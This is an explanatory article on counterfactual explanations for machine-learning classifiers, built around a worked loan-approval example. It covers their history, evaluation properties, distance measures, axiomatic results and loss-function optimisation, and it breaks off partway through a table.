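# Counterfactual explanations for machine learning: kinds of explainer, the properties they should have, and the criticisms

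## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in an input for a machine-learning model to make a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant learns that the model would have approved it if their income had been $5,000 higher. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) also lists pretrial bail, medical prescription and hiring as uses of such models. In all these settings, the decision matters a good deal to someone who cannot see how the model reached it. Often nobody else can either, because a neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and printing them out would not explain the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on the input, without describing the model's inner workings.

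Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function b that takes an input x, a list of feature values such as income or age, and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, b(x). The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, and the *factual instance* is the input whose decision someone wants explained. A *counterfactual* for x is an altered input x′ such that b(x′) ≠ b(x) and the difference between x and x′ is minimal. The definition deliberately leaves "minimal" open. It may mean that few features change or that the total change is small, and these two criteria can give different counterfactuals.

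A *counterfactual explainer* is a function f_k that takes the instance x, the classifier b and a set X of known records, and returns a set C = f_k(x, b, X) of at most k counterfactuals. C may be empty even if a counterfactual exists, because the explainer may fail to find it. The applicant usually receives a list of the features on which x and a counterfactual x′ differ, rather than all of x′.

### A loan model with three features

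Suppose a bank approves a loan if

s = 0.06 · income + 0.5 · years in job − 0.10 · debt − 3 ≥ 0,

with money in thousands of dollars. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $12,000 and has spent one year in the job. The score is 2.4 + 0.5 − 1.2 − 3 = −1.3, and the bank refuses. Any counterfactual has to find another 1.3 points.

| Change to the application | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by $21,700 | 0.002 | approve |
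| 2.6 more years in the job | 0 | approve |
| All debt cleared | −0.1 | refuse |
| All debt cleared and income up by $1,700 | 0.002 | approve |

The applicant could make up the 1.3 points with about $21,700 more income (1.3 / 0.06 ≈ 21.67, in thousands) or 2.6 more years of work (1.3 / 0.5). Clearing the debt would restore only the 1.2 points it now subtracts, which falls just short, but it would reduce the extra income needed to about $1,700. The boundary s = 0 is a plane in the three-dimensional space of inputs, so it contains infinitely many points. Which of them is nearest to the applicant depends on how one weighs a thousand dollars against a year of work, and the definition doesn't specify this.

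### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set three aims for explanations: to help the person affected understand the decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better one. People tend to conflate these aims, which require rather different counterfactuals.

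Knowing that debt alone did not cause the refusal helps the applicant understand the decision, even though no action follows from it. It is less clear whether a counterfactual explains *why* the bank refused. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, think that it does not explicitly do so, and that it instead suggests how to reach the wanted outcome. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, hold that it does explain why, in the narrow causal sense that it identifies inputs which, if changed, would change the decision. The loan table suggests that both views are partly right. Low income and the short time in the job are both causes of the refusal in this sense, but no counterfactual shows which is the main reason.

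Someone contesting a decision needs to know whether an error changed the outcome. Suppose the applicant has held the job for four years but the bank's record is missing three of them. The corrected score is 2.4 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 3 = 0.2, so the error caused the refusal. If the mistake was instead in the debt, and the applicant owed nothing, the corrected score would be −0.1 and the applicant would still be refused. Features that nobody can change, such as race, also matter when contesting a decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For black students the counterfactuals altered race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for these students depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant,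 because it describes only some of the things on which the decision depends.

Someone who wants to change the outcome, however, cannot act on a counterfactual that alters race or lowers age. They need what the literature calls *recourse*, a set of actions by which a person can obtain the wanted decision. An extra $21,700 is a 54 percent raise, which may be unattainable, while 2.6 more years in the job mostly require waiting. Verma and colleagues note that such advice assumes the classifier will be the same when the applicant returns, so waiting is also risky.

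### Neighbouring ideas

Most explanation methods in wide use are *feature attributions*, which give each feature a weight for its contribution to the model's output. LIME and SHAP are the best known. In the crudest attribution for the loan applicant, the weights are the terms of the score: income +2.4, years in job +0.5, debt −1.2. Debt is the only feature that lowers the score, but changing debt alone cannot reverse the decision. More income would reverse it, even though income already contributes the most in the applicant's favour.

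LIME and SHAP compute their weights with far more care than this, but the weights still don't show which changes would alter a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared SHAP with counterfactuals in three small examples and three business case studies on real data. Sometimes features with a large weight for the prediction had no effect on the decision, and features with little weight did affect it. The researchers also point out that an applicant who hears that income and loan amount were the two most important features can't tell whether changing one would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both might fall short.

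This is because an attribution divides up a score, whereas the decision depends on both the score and a cut-off. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 0 to −1, every contribution to the applicant's score stays the same, but either earning $5,000 more or repaying $3,000 of debt is now enough. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues note, this is not an objection to using attributions to explain predictions, which is what they were designed for.

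*Contrastive explanation* is a related but looser term. When people ask "Why P?", they usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", with Q left unspoken, a point Karimi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Tim Miller's survey of the social science literature. Q is obvious when only two decisions are possible, but otherwise someone has to specify it. An applicant may wonder why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, or why it refused rather than offering a smaller one, and the nearest counterfactuals will differ. Authors also use the term differently. For Stepin, Alonso Moral and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a contrastive explanation justifies why the output is not a different one, and a counterfactual explanation shows how it could be changed. Karimi and colleagues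 apply "contrastive explanation" to the altered input itself, which most others call a counterfactual.

*Adversarial examples* are mathematically even closer to counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, typically a picture with changes too faint for a person to notice. DeepFool, a well-known method for making them, looks for the smallest change that switches the classification, and Wachter and colleagues call the result a counterfactual under another name. Verma and colleagues reply that the aims differ, because an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, whereas a counterfactual should show an applicant a change worth knowing about. Researchers still dispute whether this difference in aim is enough to distinguish the two, and the answer depends on how realistic the altered input is.

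### The model and the world

All the counterfactuals so far are claims about a function. You can check one by changing the input, running the model and looking at the output, which is why Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider causes inside a computer system easier to establish than causes in nature. But these claims cover only the model's behavior. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a person with beliefs. The explanation describes what the model "believes" and what would change that belief, which need not match reality. A change that moves the applicant across the decision boundary does not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

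The applicant also may not be able to make the change while keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the extra $21,700 comes from moving to a new employer. Years in the job drop to zero, the score is 3.7 + 0 − 1.2 − 3, or about −0.5, and the bank refuses again. With a new employer, the raise has to be $30,000. The original counterfactual was correct about the model, but the model had not been given an applicant with $61,700 and no time in the job.

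Karimi and colleagues build their survey on this distinction. They separate the question of what profile would have led to the loan from the question of what actions would have led the applicant to develop that profile. Answering the first requires only the model, but an answer to the second, which they call a *consequential recommendation*, requires a causal account of how the features affect one another, and observational data alone cannot supply one. A good recommendation therefore also provides an explanation, but the reverse is not true. The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still organises the subject around this distinction.

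### Where the idea came from

The philosophical source is David Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Its opening example, which Arregui (2025) discusses at length in *Counterfactuals*, is that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Lewis took this to be about possible states of affairs in which kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble the actual one as closely as that permits. Lewis's later paper *Ordering Semantics* gives the condition that "if A were true, C would be true" holds at a world if and only if C is true at all the closest worlds to it where A is true.

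Lewis starts with the antecedent (no tails) and asks whether the consequent follows. An explainer works in reverse, starting with the consequent (approval) and searching for the closest antecedent that brings it about. Both need a measure of closeness, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives counterexamples to Lewis's account of which similarities should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer family of analyses that replaces overall similarity with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on its causes. Wachter and colleagues say their method is closer to this family in execution, because it alters chosen variables directly, but they assume no knowledge of the causes and let the choice of distance measure depend on the case.

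Computer scientists had meanwhile arrived at a similar problem through practical work, and called it *inverse classification*. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010), in *The Inverse Classification Problem*, describe it as determining the features of a record that will result in a desired class label. MC-SC2's *inverse classification* bibliography, maintained by a research project in Lisbon, lists an earlier paper, from 2000, by Mannino and Koushik on finding the lowest-cost change of this kind with a genetic algorithm. The purpose was to support decisions, with little attention to explanation.

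In 2014, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, made explanation the goal, using a problem from online advertising. Advertisers want to keep their advertisements off objectionable web pages, so a classifier with a vocabulary of many thousands of words sorts the pages, and staff have to account for the ones it blocks. Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words such that removing all of them from the page changes its class. For one page classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome", which makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. The explanation thus revealed something about both the model and the web. It was also useful to people other than the one affected by the decision, including managers, customer-facing staff and the developers who had to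 repair the model.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues gave the idea its present form. In their example, an applicant is told that they were denied a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Martens and Provost had only removed words, but Wachter and colleagues allowed any feature to take a new value. They also showed that standard optimisation could find these values, and tied the proposal to European data protection law. Verma and colleagues date counterfactual explanations from 2017. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, date the approach from 2014 and object that later writers wrongly took it to apply only to documents. The 2014 explanations meet the definition given above, since they are minimal changes that switch a decision, but most of the public attention came with the 2017 paper.

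### The reviews, and the order of work

Methods multiplied so quickly after 2017 that reviews were soon needed, and the main early ones cover different aspects of the field. The first version of Verma and colleagues' review compared 39 papers on a single rubric, which included how much access to the model each method needs and whether it respects the data and the causal relations between features. Karimi and colleagues tabulated more than fifty technical papers from the standpoint of recourse, and found that the vast majority produced explanations rather than recommendations. Stepin and colleagues searched the literature systematically and examined how far the computational methods rest on the theories of explanation they invoke. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, covered 100 methods, 48 of them missing from the two reviews of 2020,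 and looked at how their inventors had evaluated them. Only 7 came with a study comparing methods on actual users. These counts date from 2020 and 2021, and much has been published since.

Giving the loan applicant a counterfactual takes several steps, which come in a fairly natural order. The first is to define what the counterfactual has to satisfy, beginning with what "minimal" means. The second is to choose a method for finding it, either optimisation or a search through examples and rules. The result has to be limited to inputs that could really occur and changes the applicant could make, and it may be better to offer several counterfactuals than one. The next step is to check that the advice still holds if the data changes slightly or the model is retrained. It is worth comparing explainers on benchmarks, testing their output on people, and issuing the explanation to the applicant only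 after that check. Legal duties also apply once the explanation is issued.

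## Stating what the counterfactual must satisfy

By definition, a counterfactual only has to switch the decision with a minimal change. Applicants will expect more, such as advice that someone in their position could follow, and researchers have turned these expectations into a list of properties. Most of the properties have a formula, so explainers can be designed to optimize for them and benchmarks can measure them, but papers sometimes use the same name for different properties.

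### Properties of the counterfactual

A counterfactual x′ is *valid* if the model b gives it the wanted decision y′, that is, if b(x′) = y′. With only two possible decisions, this is the same as b(x′) ≠ b(x). The usual measure is n_val / n, the share of explained instances whose counterfactual is valid. For models that predict a number instead of a decision, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 explainers, measures validity by the average gap between the prediction for x′ and a target value.

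Validity also affects how to read the other scores. *FlowCF* (2026), which presents an explainer for tables of mixed data, averages the size of the change over valid counterfactuals only. This is reasonable, since the distance to an input that doesn't switch the decision means little. But it can make an explainer that fails on applicants far from the boundary look better than it is, because the hardest cases drop out of the average.

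*Proximity* is how small the total change is under some distance d(x, x′). Wachter and colleagues proposed adding up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

A feature's MAD is the median distance of the records from the feature's median in the reference data. If the MADs among the bank's applicants are 10 for income and 4 for debt, both in thousands of dollars, and 2 for years in the job, then 2.6 more years in the job counts as a distance of 2.6 / 2 = 1.3, and $21,700 more income counts as 21.7 / 10 = 2.17. Categories such as type of housing have no MAD, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of category as 1. They decided against weights based on how common each category is, because a new degree is hard to get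 however many people hold one.

*Sparsity* is how few features change. The formula is ‖x − x′‖₀, the number of features on which x and x′ differ, often divided by the total number of features. This counts small changes as much as large ones, so *DiCoFlex* (2025) ignores any change in a continuous feature that is smaller than 5 percent of the feature's range. If incomes in the data span $200,000, a $5,000 raise would not count. Papers differ on whether a higher score is better. *FlowCF* reports the share of features that change, so lower is better, whereas *CounterFlowNet* (2026) reports the share that stay the same. For proximity, Mothilal and colleagues negate the distance, so higher is better.

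A counterfactual has *plausibility* if it resembles real data. A simple measure is the distance from x′ to the nearest record z in the reference set X, or min d(x′, z). Suppose the nearest record to both counterfactuals above has an income of $42,000, a debt of $10,000 and four years in the job. The counterfactual with 3.6 years in the job is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 away from that record. The one with an income of $61,700 is 3.97 away, so it is less plausible. Other measures estimate the probability of x′ under the data distribution, or compare the density of records around x′ with the density around its neighbours (the *local outlier factor*). *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild real records, and treats a large error in rebuilding x′ as a sign that x′ is unusual.

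A counterfactual is *actionable* if it changes only features in a set A that the person can change, and only in possible directions. In symbols, {i : xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ} ⊆ A, with a sign restriction on each difference. For the loan applicant, debt can fall and time in the job can only rise. The measure is the share of counterfactuals that pass this test. The test checks each feature separately, so a counterfactual can pass even if nobody could make all its changes together.

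*Causal consistency* covers part of that gap. It requires x′ to be consistent with the known effects of features on one another. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a new degree takes time to earn, so a counterfactual with a higher degree must also have a higher age. One can write each relation as a condition φ(x, x′) and report the share of counterfactuals that satisfy all of them. *FCx* (2026) does roughly this with logical constraints on single features and pairs of features. A structural causal model can replace the list of conditions.

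The remaining properties concern a set C of counterfactuals for the same person. *Diversity* is how much they differ, commonly measured as the average distance between pairs in C. In the loan example, the counterfactual with 2.6 more years and the one with $21,700 more income are 1.3 + 2.17 = 3.47 apart. Offering 2.6 more years and 2.7 more years would give a diversity of 0.05 and leave the person no real choice. Mothilal and colleagues instead use the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals.

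*Discriminative power* is how well someone could work out the model's behavior near x from the counterfactuals alone. Mothilal and colleagues simulate that person with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each nearby record the decision of the closest example, either x or one of the counterfactuals. They measure discriminative power by the rule's accuracy. With 3.6 years in the job as the only counterfactual, the rule predicts approval for anyone with more than 2.3 years and refusal for everyone else. It therefore wrongly predicts refusal for a person with $60,000 of income, $12,000 of debt and two years in the job, whom the bank would approve with a score of 0.4. Adding the $61,700 counterfactual corrects the error. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examines how far measures like these match human judgement.

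### Properties of the explainer

*Coverage* is the share of requests for which the explainer returns at least one counterfactual (C ≠ ∅). It should be read together with validity. Suppose one explainer returns counterfactuals for 60 of 100 applicants, all of them valid, while another returns one for every applicant, of which 80 are valid. The first has perfect validity and 60 percent coverage. The second has lower validity but gives 20 more applicants a valid counterfactual.

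*Stability* means that similar instances get similar counterfactuals. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures the lack of it as

E[ d( f(x), f(x̃) ) ],

the expected distance between the counterfactual for x and the one for a slightly altered copy x̃. If x̃ = x, the same formula shows how much the answer varies between runs of an explainer that starts from random points. Stability is not always desirable. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) raises the question of whether explanations should stay the same after a slight change or reflect it, and answers that this depends on the application.

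*Speed* is the time needed per counterfactual or per batch. Average run times in Furman and colleagues' benchmark ranged from under one second to over 470 seconds.

*Fairness* has at least three versions. One requires that x′ remain valid if the person's ethnicity or another protected feature also changes. Another requires that x′ leave protected features unchanged. A third requires that the average distance d(x, x′) be about the same for different groups, or that similar individuals get similar options. *Fair Recourse for All* addresses both of these comparisons. An explainer can satisfy the second version and violate the third if it never changes race but gives one group far more demanding advice than another.

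### Words with more than one meaning

"Feasibility" is the most confusing term. Some authors use it to mean plausibility and others actionability, although a counterfactual can have either without the other. A counterfactual that makes an applicant ten years younger may be plausible, but the applicant cannot become younger. Clearing a debt may be possible, but the result would be implausible if hardly anyone in the records were free of debt. Verma and colleagues list feasibility as a measure of whether causal constraints hold, and *FCx* reports the share of logical constraints satisfied as a "feasibility score". Mothilal and colleagues use the term more broadly to cover proximity, sparsity, the user's own limits and causal relations.

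"Robustness" is almost as ambiguous. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) found four kinds of robustness that researchers study separately. A counterfactual may have to stay valid when the bank retrains its model, when it picks a different model of similar accuracy, or when the applicant carries out the advice imprecisely. The fourth kind, robustness to input changes, is what the definitions above call stability. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) defines it the same way, as producing similar counterfactuals for similar inputs that get the same prediction.

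In the loan example, the advice is robust to changes in the input but not to changes in the model. An applicant who earns $100 more than ours needs 2.588 more years in the job instead of 2.6, so the advice barely changes. But 2.6 more years bring the score to exactly 0, so the advice fails if the bank raises its cut-off by any amount. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* nevertheless uses a single definition of robustness for both kinds of change.

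Even "diversity" is ambiguous. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses it to mean how varied the changed features are within one counterfactual.

### How the distance decides the answer

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bases every measure of a counterfactual except validity and sparsity on a distance function. The same is largely true of the formulas above. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists many distances in use and notes that the choice significantly affects the results.

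Two common distance measures give different results for the loan. The MAD-weighted distance above is a version of L1, or Manhattan, distance because it adds up the separate changes. Euclidean distance squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root. The table shows both, with each change measured in units of its feature's MAD.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | L1 distance | Euclidean distance |
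|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 more years in the job | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| $21,700 more income | 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Debt cleared, $1,700 more income | 2 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| About $5,100 more income, $1,400 less debt, 1.7 more years | 3 | 1.71 | 1.05 |

Under L1 distance the nearest counterfactual changes only the years in the job. Under Euclidean distance it changes all three features.

This happens because the two distances grow differently as a feature changes. A change of one MAD adds 0.6 points to the score if made in income, 1.0 in years in the job and 0.4 in debt. Under L1, each further step in a feature adds the same distance as the last, so the shortest route gets all 1.3 points from years in the job, the feature that adds the most per step. When the distance is squared, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing and each later step adds more, so the total is smallest when each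 feature moves in proportion to what it adds to the score. The nearest point is then 0.51 MADs away in income, 0.86 in years in the job and 0.34 in debt, in the same ratio as 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4.

Without scaling, the nearest counterfactual depends on the units of measurement. With money in thousands of dollars and time in years, the nearest counterfactual under plain Euclidean distance is about 2.5 more years, $300 more income and $500 less debt. If time is recorded in months instead, it becomes 3.5 more months, $5,100 more income and $8,500 less debt, although nothing about the applicant or the bank has changed.

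Wachter and colleagues met this problem when they used their law-school network to find what would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Unscaled squared distance raised the exam score only to 20.6 but the grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1. MAD-weighted L1 distance left the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9, a change that is much easier to describe in a sentence.

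MAD weighting has its own weaknesses. The MAD measures how much a feature varies between people, which is only a rough guide to how hard it is for one person to change it. The weighting also makes the counterfactual depend on who else applies. If the MAD of time in the job fell below 1.2 years among the bank's applicants, the nearest L1 counterfactual for the same person would switch from waiting to earning $21,700 more. And if more than half of the records share one value of a feature, its MAD is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

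### Properties that pull against each other

Sparsity and proximity conflict in the table, where the Euclidean-nearest counterfactual changes the most features. Under L1 they tend to agree. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that sparse methods also had better proximity. But the two can still conflict under L1. If the loan applicant can wait at most two years, the L1-nearest counterfactual is two more years and $5,000 more income, at a distance of 1.5. Changing income alone would be sparser, but at a distance of 2.17.

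Proximity also conflicts with plausibility, because the nearest point across the boundary may lie where there are no real people. *P²CE* (2026) illustrates this with a close counterfactual that falls outside the data, and Furman and colleagues found that the methods with the closest counterfactuals sometimes put them in regions with little data. In *CounterFlowNet*, reducing the weight on plausibility in the objective gave closer, sparser and less plausible counterfactuals, but reducing the weight on proximity also made them less plausible. This is probably because x is itself a real record, so a counterfactual near it tends to be near the data too.

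Greater diversity reduces proximity almost by definition, because any counterfactual added to the nearest one is further from the original input. It can also reduce plausibility. In the comparison on 140 datasets, Wachter and colleagues' method took opposite places in the rankings for diversity and plausibility. When features are strongly related, as when people with high incomes nearly always have large debts, an explainer cannot vary them separately and still produce realistic counterfactuals.

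Validity can conflict with keeping the change small. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varied the weights on these two properties for three datasets, and more weight on a small change generally meant that fewer decisions switched. Requiring actionability can reduce coverage. If debt is the only thing the loan applicant can change, no counterfactual exists, because even clearing the debt is not enough.

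Some properties reinforce each other. When the input changes slightly, the single nearest counterfactual may switch from changing one feature to changing another, while a list containing both options hardly changes. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) uses this idea, reporting several counterfactuals to make the explanation more stable.

One way to settle the conflicts is to combine the properties as penalties in a single objective, as Verma and colleagues do in their review. The weights then determine how much of one property to give up for another, and the right weights are hard to choose. *P²CE* and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) instead look for the *Pareto front*, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better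 on at least one. If the criteria are number of changes and Euclidean distance, two of the four loan counterfactuals are on the Pareto front: the one that changes only years and the one that changes everything.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* then proposes choosing the candidate closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value on each criterion. The user doesn't have to state preferences, but the choice still depends on how the criteria are scaled. Waiting 2.6 years is clearly the closest if each criterion is divided by its range across all four candidates, but it ties with the other candidate left on the front if the range covers only those two. An applicant who cannot wait might want neither and prefer the $21,700 raise, which the front excluded.

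### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask which requirements an explainer can guarantee together for every model and every input. They assume that each feature has finitely many values and treat an explanation E as a set of feature values, such as "3.6 years in the job", instead of a complete altered input. They state nine axioms.

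| Axiom | Requirement for an instance x and every explanation E of its decision |
|---|---|
| Success | The explainer returns at least one E |
| Non-Triviality | E is not empty |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that x has |
| Coreness | E contains only values common to all instances with x's decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Every instance that differs from x in exactly the values in E gets another decision |
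| Novelty | E contains no value that x has |
| Strong Validity | Every instance that contains E gets another decision |
| Weak Validity | x gets another decision once the values in E replace its own |

"Feasibility" here has yet another meaning, unrelated to what is realistic or achievable. The axioms are based on two forms of explanation. A *necessary reason* has the form "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", and a *sufficient reason* has the form "if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different".

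Amgoud and Cooper's running example is a classifier that picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Every instance that leads to the beach is hot, so "hot" is a core value of that decision. The mountain has no core values, because its two instances (mild and climbing, freezing and skiing) have nothing in common. Suppose an explainer satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness, and someone asks about a mild day with a friend who likes climbing. Success requires the explainer to give some explanation E. Coreness allows E to contain only core values of "mountain", and there are none, so E must be empty. Non-Triviality forbids an empty explanation, so no explainer can satisfy all three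 properties.

Six other sets are also incompatible. Each consists of Success together with one of the following:

- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the decision is the cinema. Changing the temperature to mild, the activity to climbing, or both to mild and skiing still gives the cinema, so there is no part of the instance for which every change would work.
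- Feasibility and Weak Validity. Putting x's own values back into x changes nothing.
- Novelty and Strong Validity. The only combination that guarantees another decision may include a value that x already has.
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty. A non-empty E cannot come entirely from x and also share nothing with it.
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility. The two mountain instances would need the same explanation, but they have no value in common from which to build it.
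- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty. With two yes/no features, "yes, yes" and "no, no" may get the same decision. Between them they use every value, so no value is new to both.

Success appears in all seven incompatible sets because an explainer that never returns anything trivially satisfies the other eight axioms. Some axioms also imply others. For example, Strong Validity implies Weak Validity. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every combination is possible unless it violates one of these implications or contains one of the seven sets.

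They also prove that particular groups of axioms correspond exactly to five types of counterfactual. The table gives each type's explanations for the mild day with climbing, leaving out any that contain an unnecessary value.

| Type | Defining axioms | Why not the mountain? | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none | no |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | if not mild; if not climbing | no |
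| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | if hot; if reading; if freezing and climbing; if mild and skiing | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | if hot; if reading | no |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | if hot; if reading; if freezing; if skiing | yes |

"If freezing" is a credulous reason but not a sceptical one, because it changes this decision only if the friend still likes climbing. If the friend likes skiing instead, the decision on a freezing day is still the mountain. "If hot" is sceptical as well as credulous, because a hot day rules out the mountain whatever the friend likes.

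Nearly all existing explainers produce credulous sufficient reasons. They look for one altered input with a different decision and report how it differs from x, which is how this type is defined. The loan advice is also credulous. With 3.6 years in the job, our applicant gets the loan, but someone with the same 3.6 years, the same debt and an income of $30,000 does not. A sceptical reason would have to work whatever the other features are. If debts never exceed $50,000, an income of $133,400 would be enough, even for an applicant with no time in the job. That guarantee would protect someone who has to change employers to get a raise, but the required income is more than twice the $61,700 that is enough if the other features stay the same.

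Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, where they exist, fit human preferences better because they are shorter and fewer, citing findings in cognitive science that people like concise explanations. However, such reasons may be rare for numerical features. The refused loan applicant has none, since income, debt and time in the job can all change for the worse without reversing the refusal.

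### What the theorems leave open

None of the nine axioms concerns distance, the number of changes, resemblance to data or what a person can do. Amgoud and Cooper see these informal properties as ways to choose among explanations of the same type. They prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all candidate explanations, places every credulous sufficient reason above the rest, and returns the top of the ranking. L1 and Euclidean distance give two such rankings, so their different results for the loan belong to the same type.

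The theorems therefore allow a counterfactual to be close, sparse and plausible at once. For example, the advice to wait 2.6 years is the nearest counterfactual under L1, changes one feature and lies close to a real record. Whether such a counterfactual exists depends on the model, the data and the distance measure. Furman and colleagues found that none of the 14 methods they compared was best on every measure, but this does not show that a better method is impossible.

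The theorems limit what an explainer can guarantee. An explainer restricted to core values can still answer every question about the beach, but none about the mountain, so a developer who wants explanations of that kind has to accept coverage below 100 percent. Requiring actionability can also reduce coverage for the ordinary type, credulous sufficient reasons. These always exist if the model makes at least two different decisions, but those that use only actionable features may not, and Amgoud and Cooper note that Success can then fail.

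Some properties are much harder to verify than others. For models expressed as logical formulas over yes/no features, checking that a proposed change switches the decision takes only one run of the model. Checking that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every such formula. Simple models such as the bank's linear score don't have this problem, but for complex ones an explainer can usually confirm that its counterfactual is valid but not that it is the nearest.

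## Finding a counterfactual by optimisation

An explainer has to find an input that meets the requirements. With 20 features and ten candidate values for each, trying every possibility would mean running 10²⁰ altered inputs through the model. Explainers avoid this in four main ways. Optimisation methods write the requirements as a single function and minimise it with a standard algorithm. Heuristic search changes the input in small steps, choosing the change that looks best at each one. Instance-based methods choose the counterfactual from existing records. Decision-tree methods train a small tree to imitate the model and use its branches to find the counterfactual. Most published explainers use optimisation.

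Explainers also differ in how much access to the model they need. A *model-agnostic* explainer only has to run the model on chosen inputs, while a *model-specific* one relies on the inner workings of a particular kind of model. Explainers also take the values in x′ from different places. *Endogenous* counterfactuals consist of feature values found in real records, while *exogenous* ones have no such restriction. Optimisation usually gives exogenous counterfactuals, so the change suggested to our applicant may be to reach 3.6 years in the job even if no record in the bank's files has that value.

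### Minimising a loss function

The method that Wachter and colleagues proposed minimises a *loss function* with two terms:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's numerical output for the altered input and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises moving away from x, and λ sets how much the first counts relative to the second. Neural networks are trained in much the same way, except that here the algorithm adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well. They used Adam, a popular form of gradient descent.

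The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target y′, a tolerance ε, a starting value for λ and random starting values for x′.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature of x′ increases, and move x′ a small step in the opposite direction. Repeat until the loss stops falling.
3. If f(x′) is still more than ε from y′, increase λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat the search from other random starting values and keep the best result.

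In the loan example, the output is the score s and the target is 0, the lowest score the bank approves. The distance d is the squared Euclidean distance, with each change measured in units of its feature's MAD. As before, an increase of one MAD changes the score by 0.6 points for income, 1.0 for years in the job and −0.4 for debt. For simplicity, the search starts from the applicant's own values with λ = 1. The loss then falls fastest if the three features change in the proportions 0.6, 1.0 and −0.4. A step of size 0.1 adds $1,560 of income and 0.52 years in the job and removes $416 of debt, which raises the score from −1.3 to −0.90. The next step raises it to −0.71, and the steps keep shrinking until the score settles at −0.52.

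A little algebra shows why it stops there. Write u for the list of changes in MADs and g for (0.6, 1.0, −0.4), so that s = −1.3 + g·u. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives u = −λsg. Since g·g = 0.36 + 1 + 0.16 = 1.52, substituting u into the score gives s = −1.3 − 1.52λs, and therefore

s = −1.3 / (1 + 1.52λ).

| λ | Extra income | Extra years in job | Debt repaid | Score | Decision |
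|---|---|---|---|---|---|
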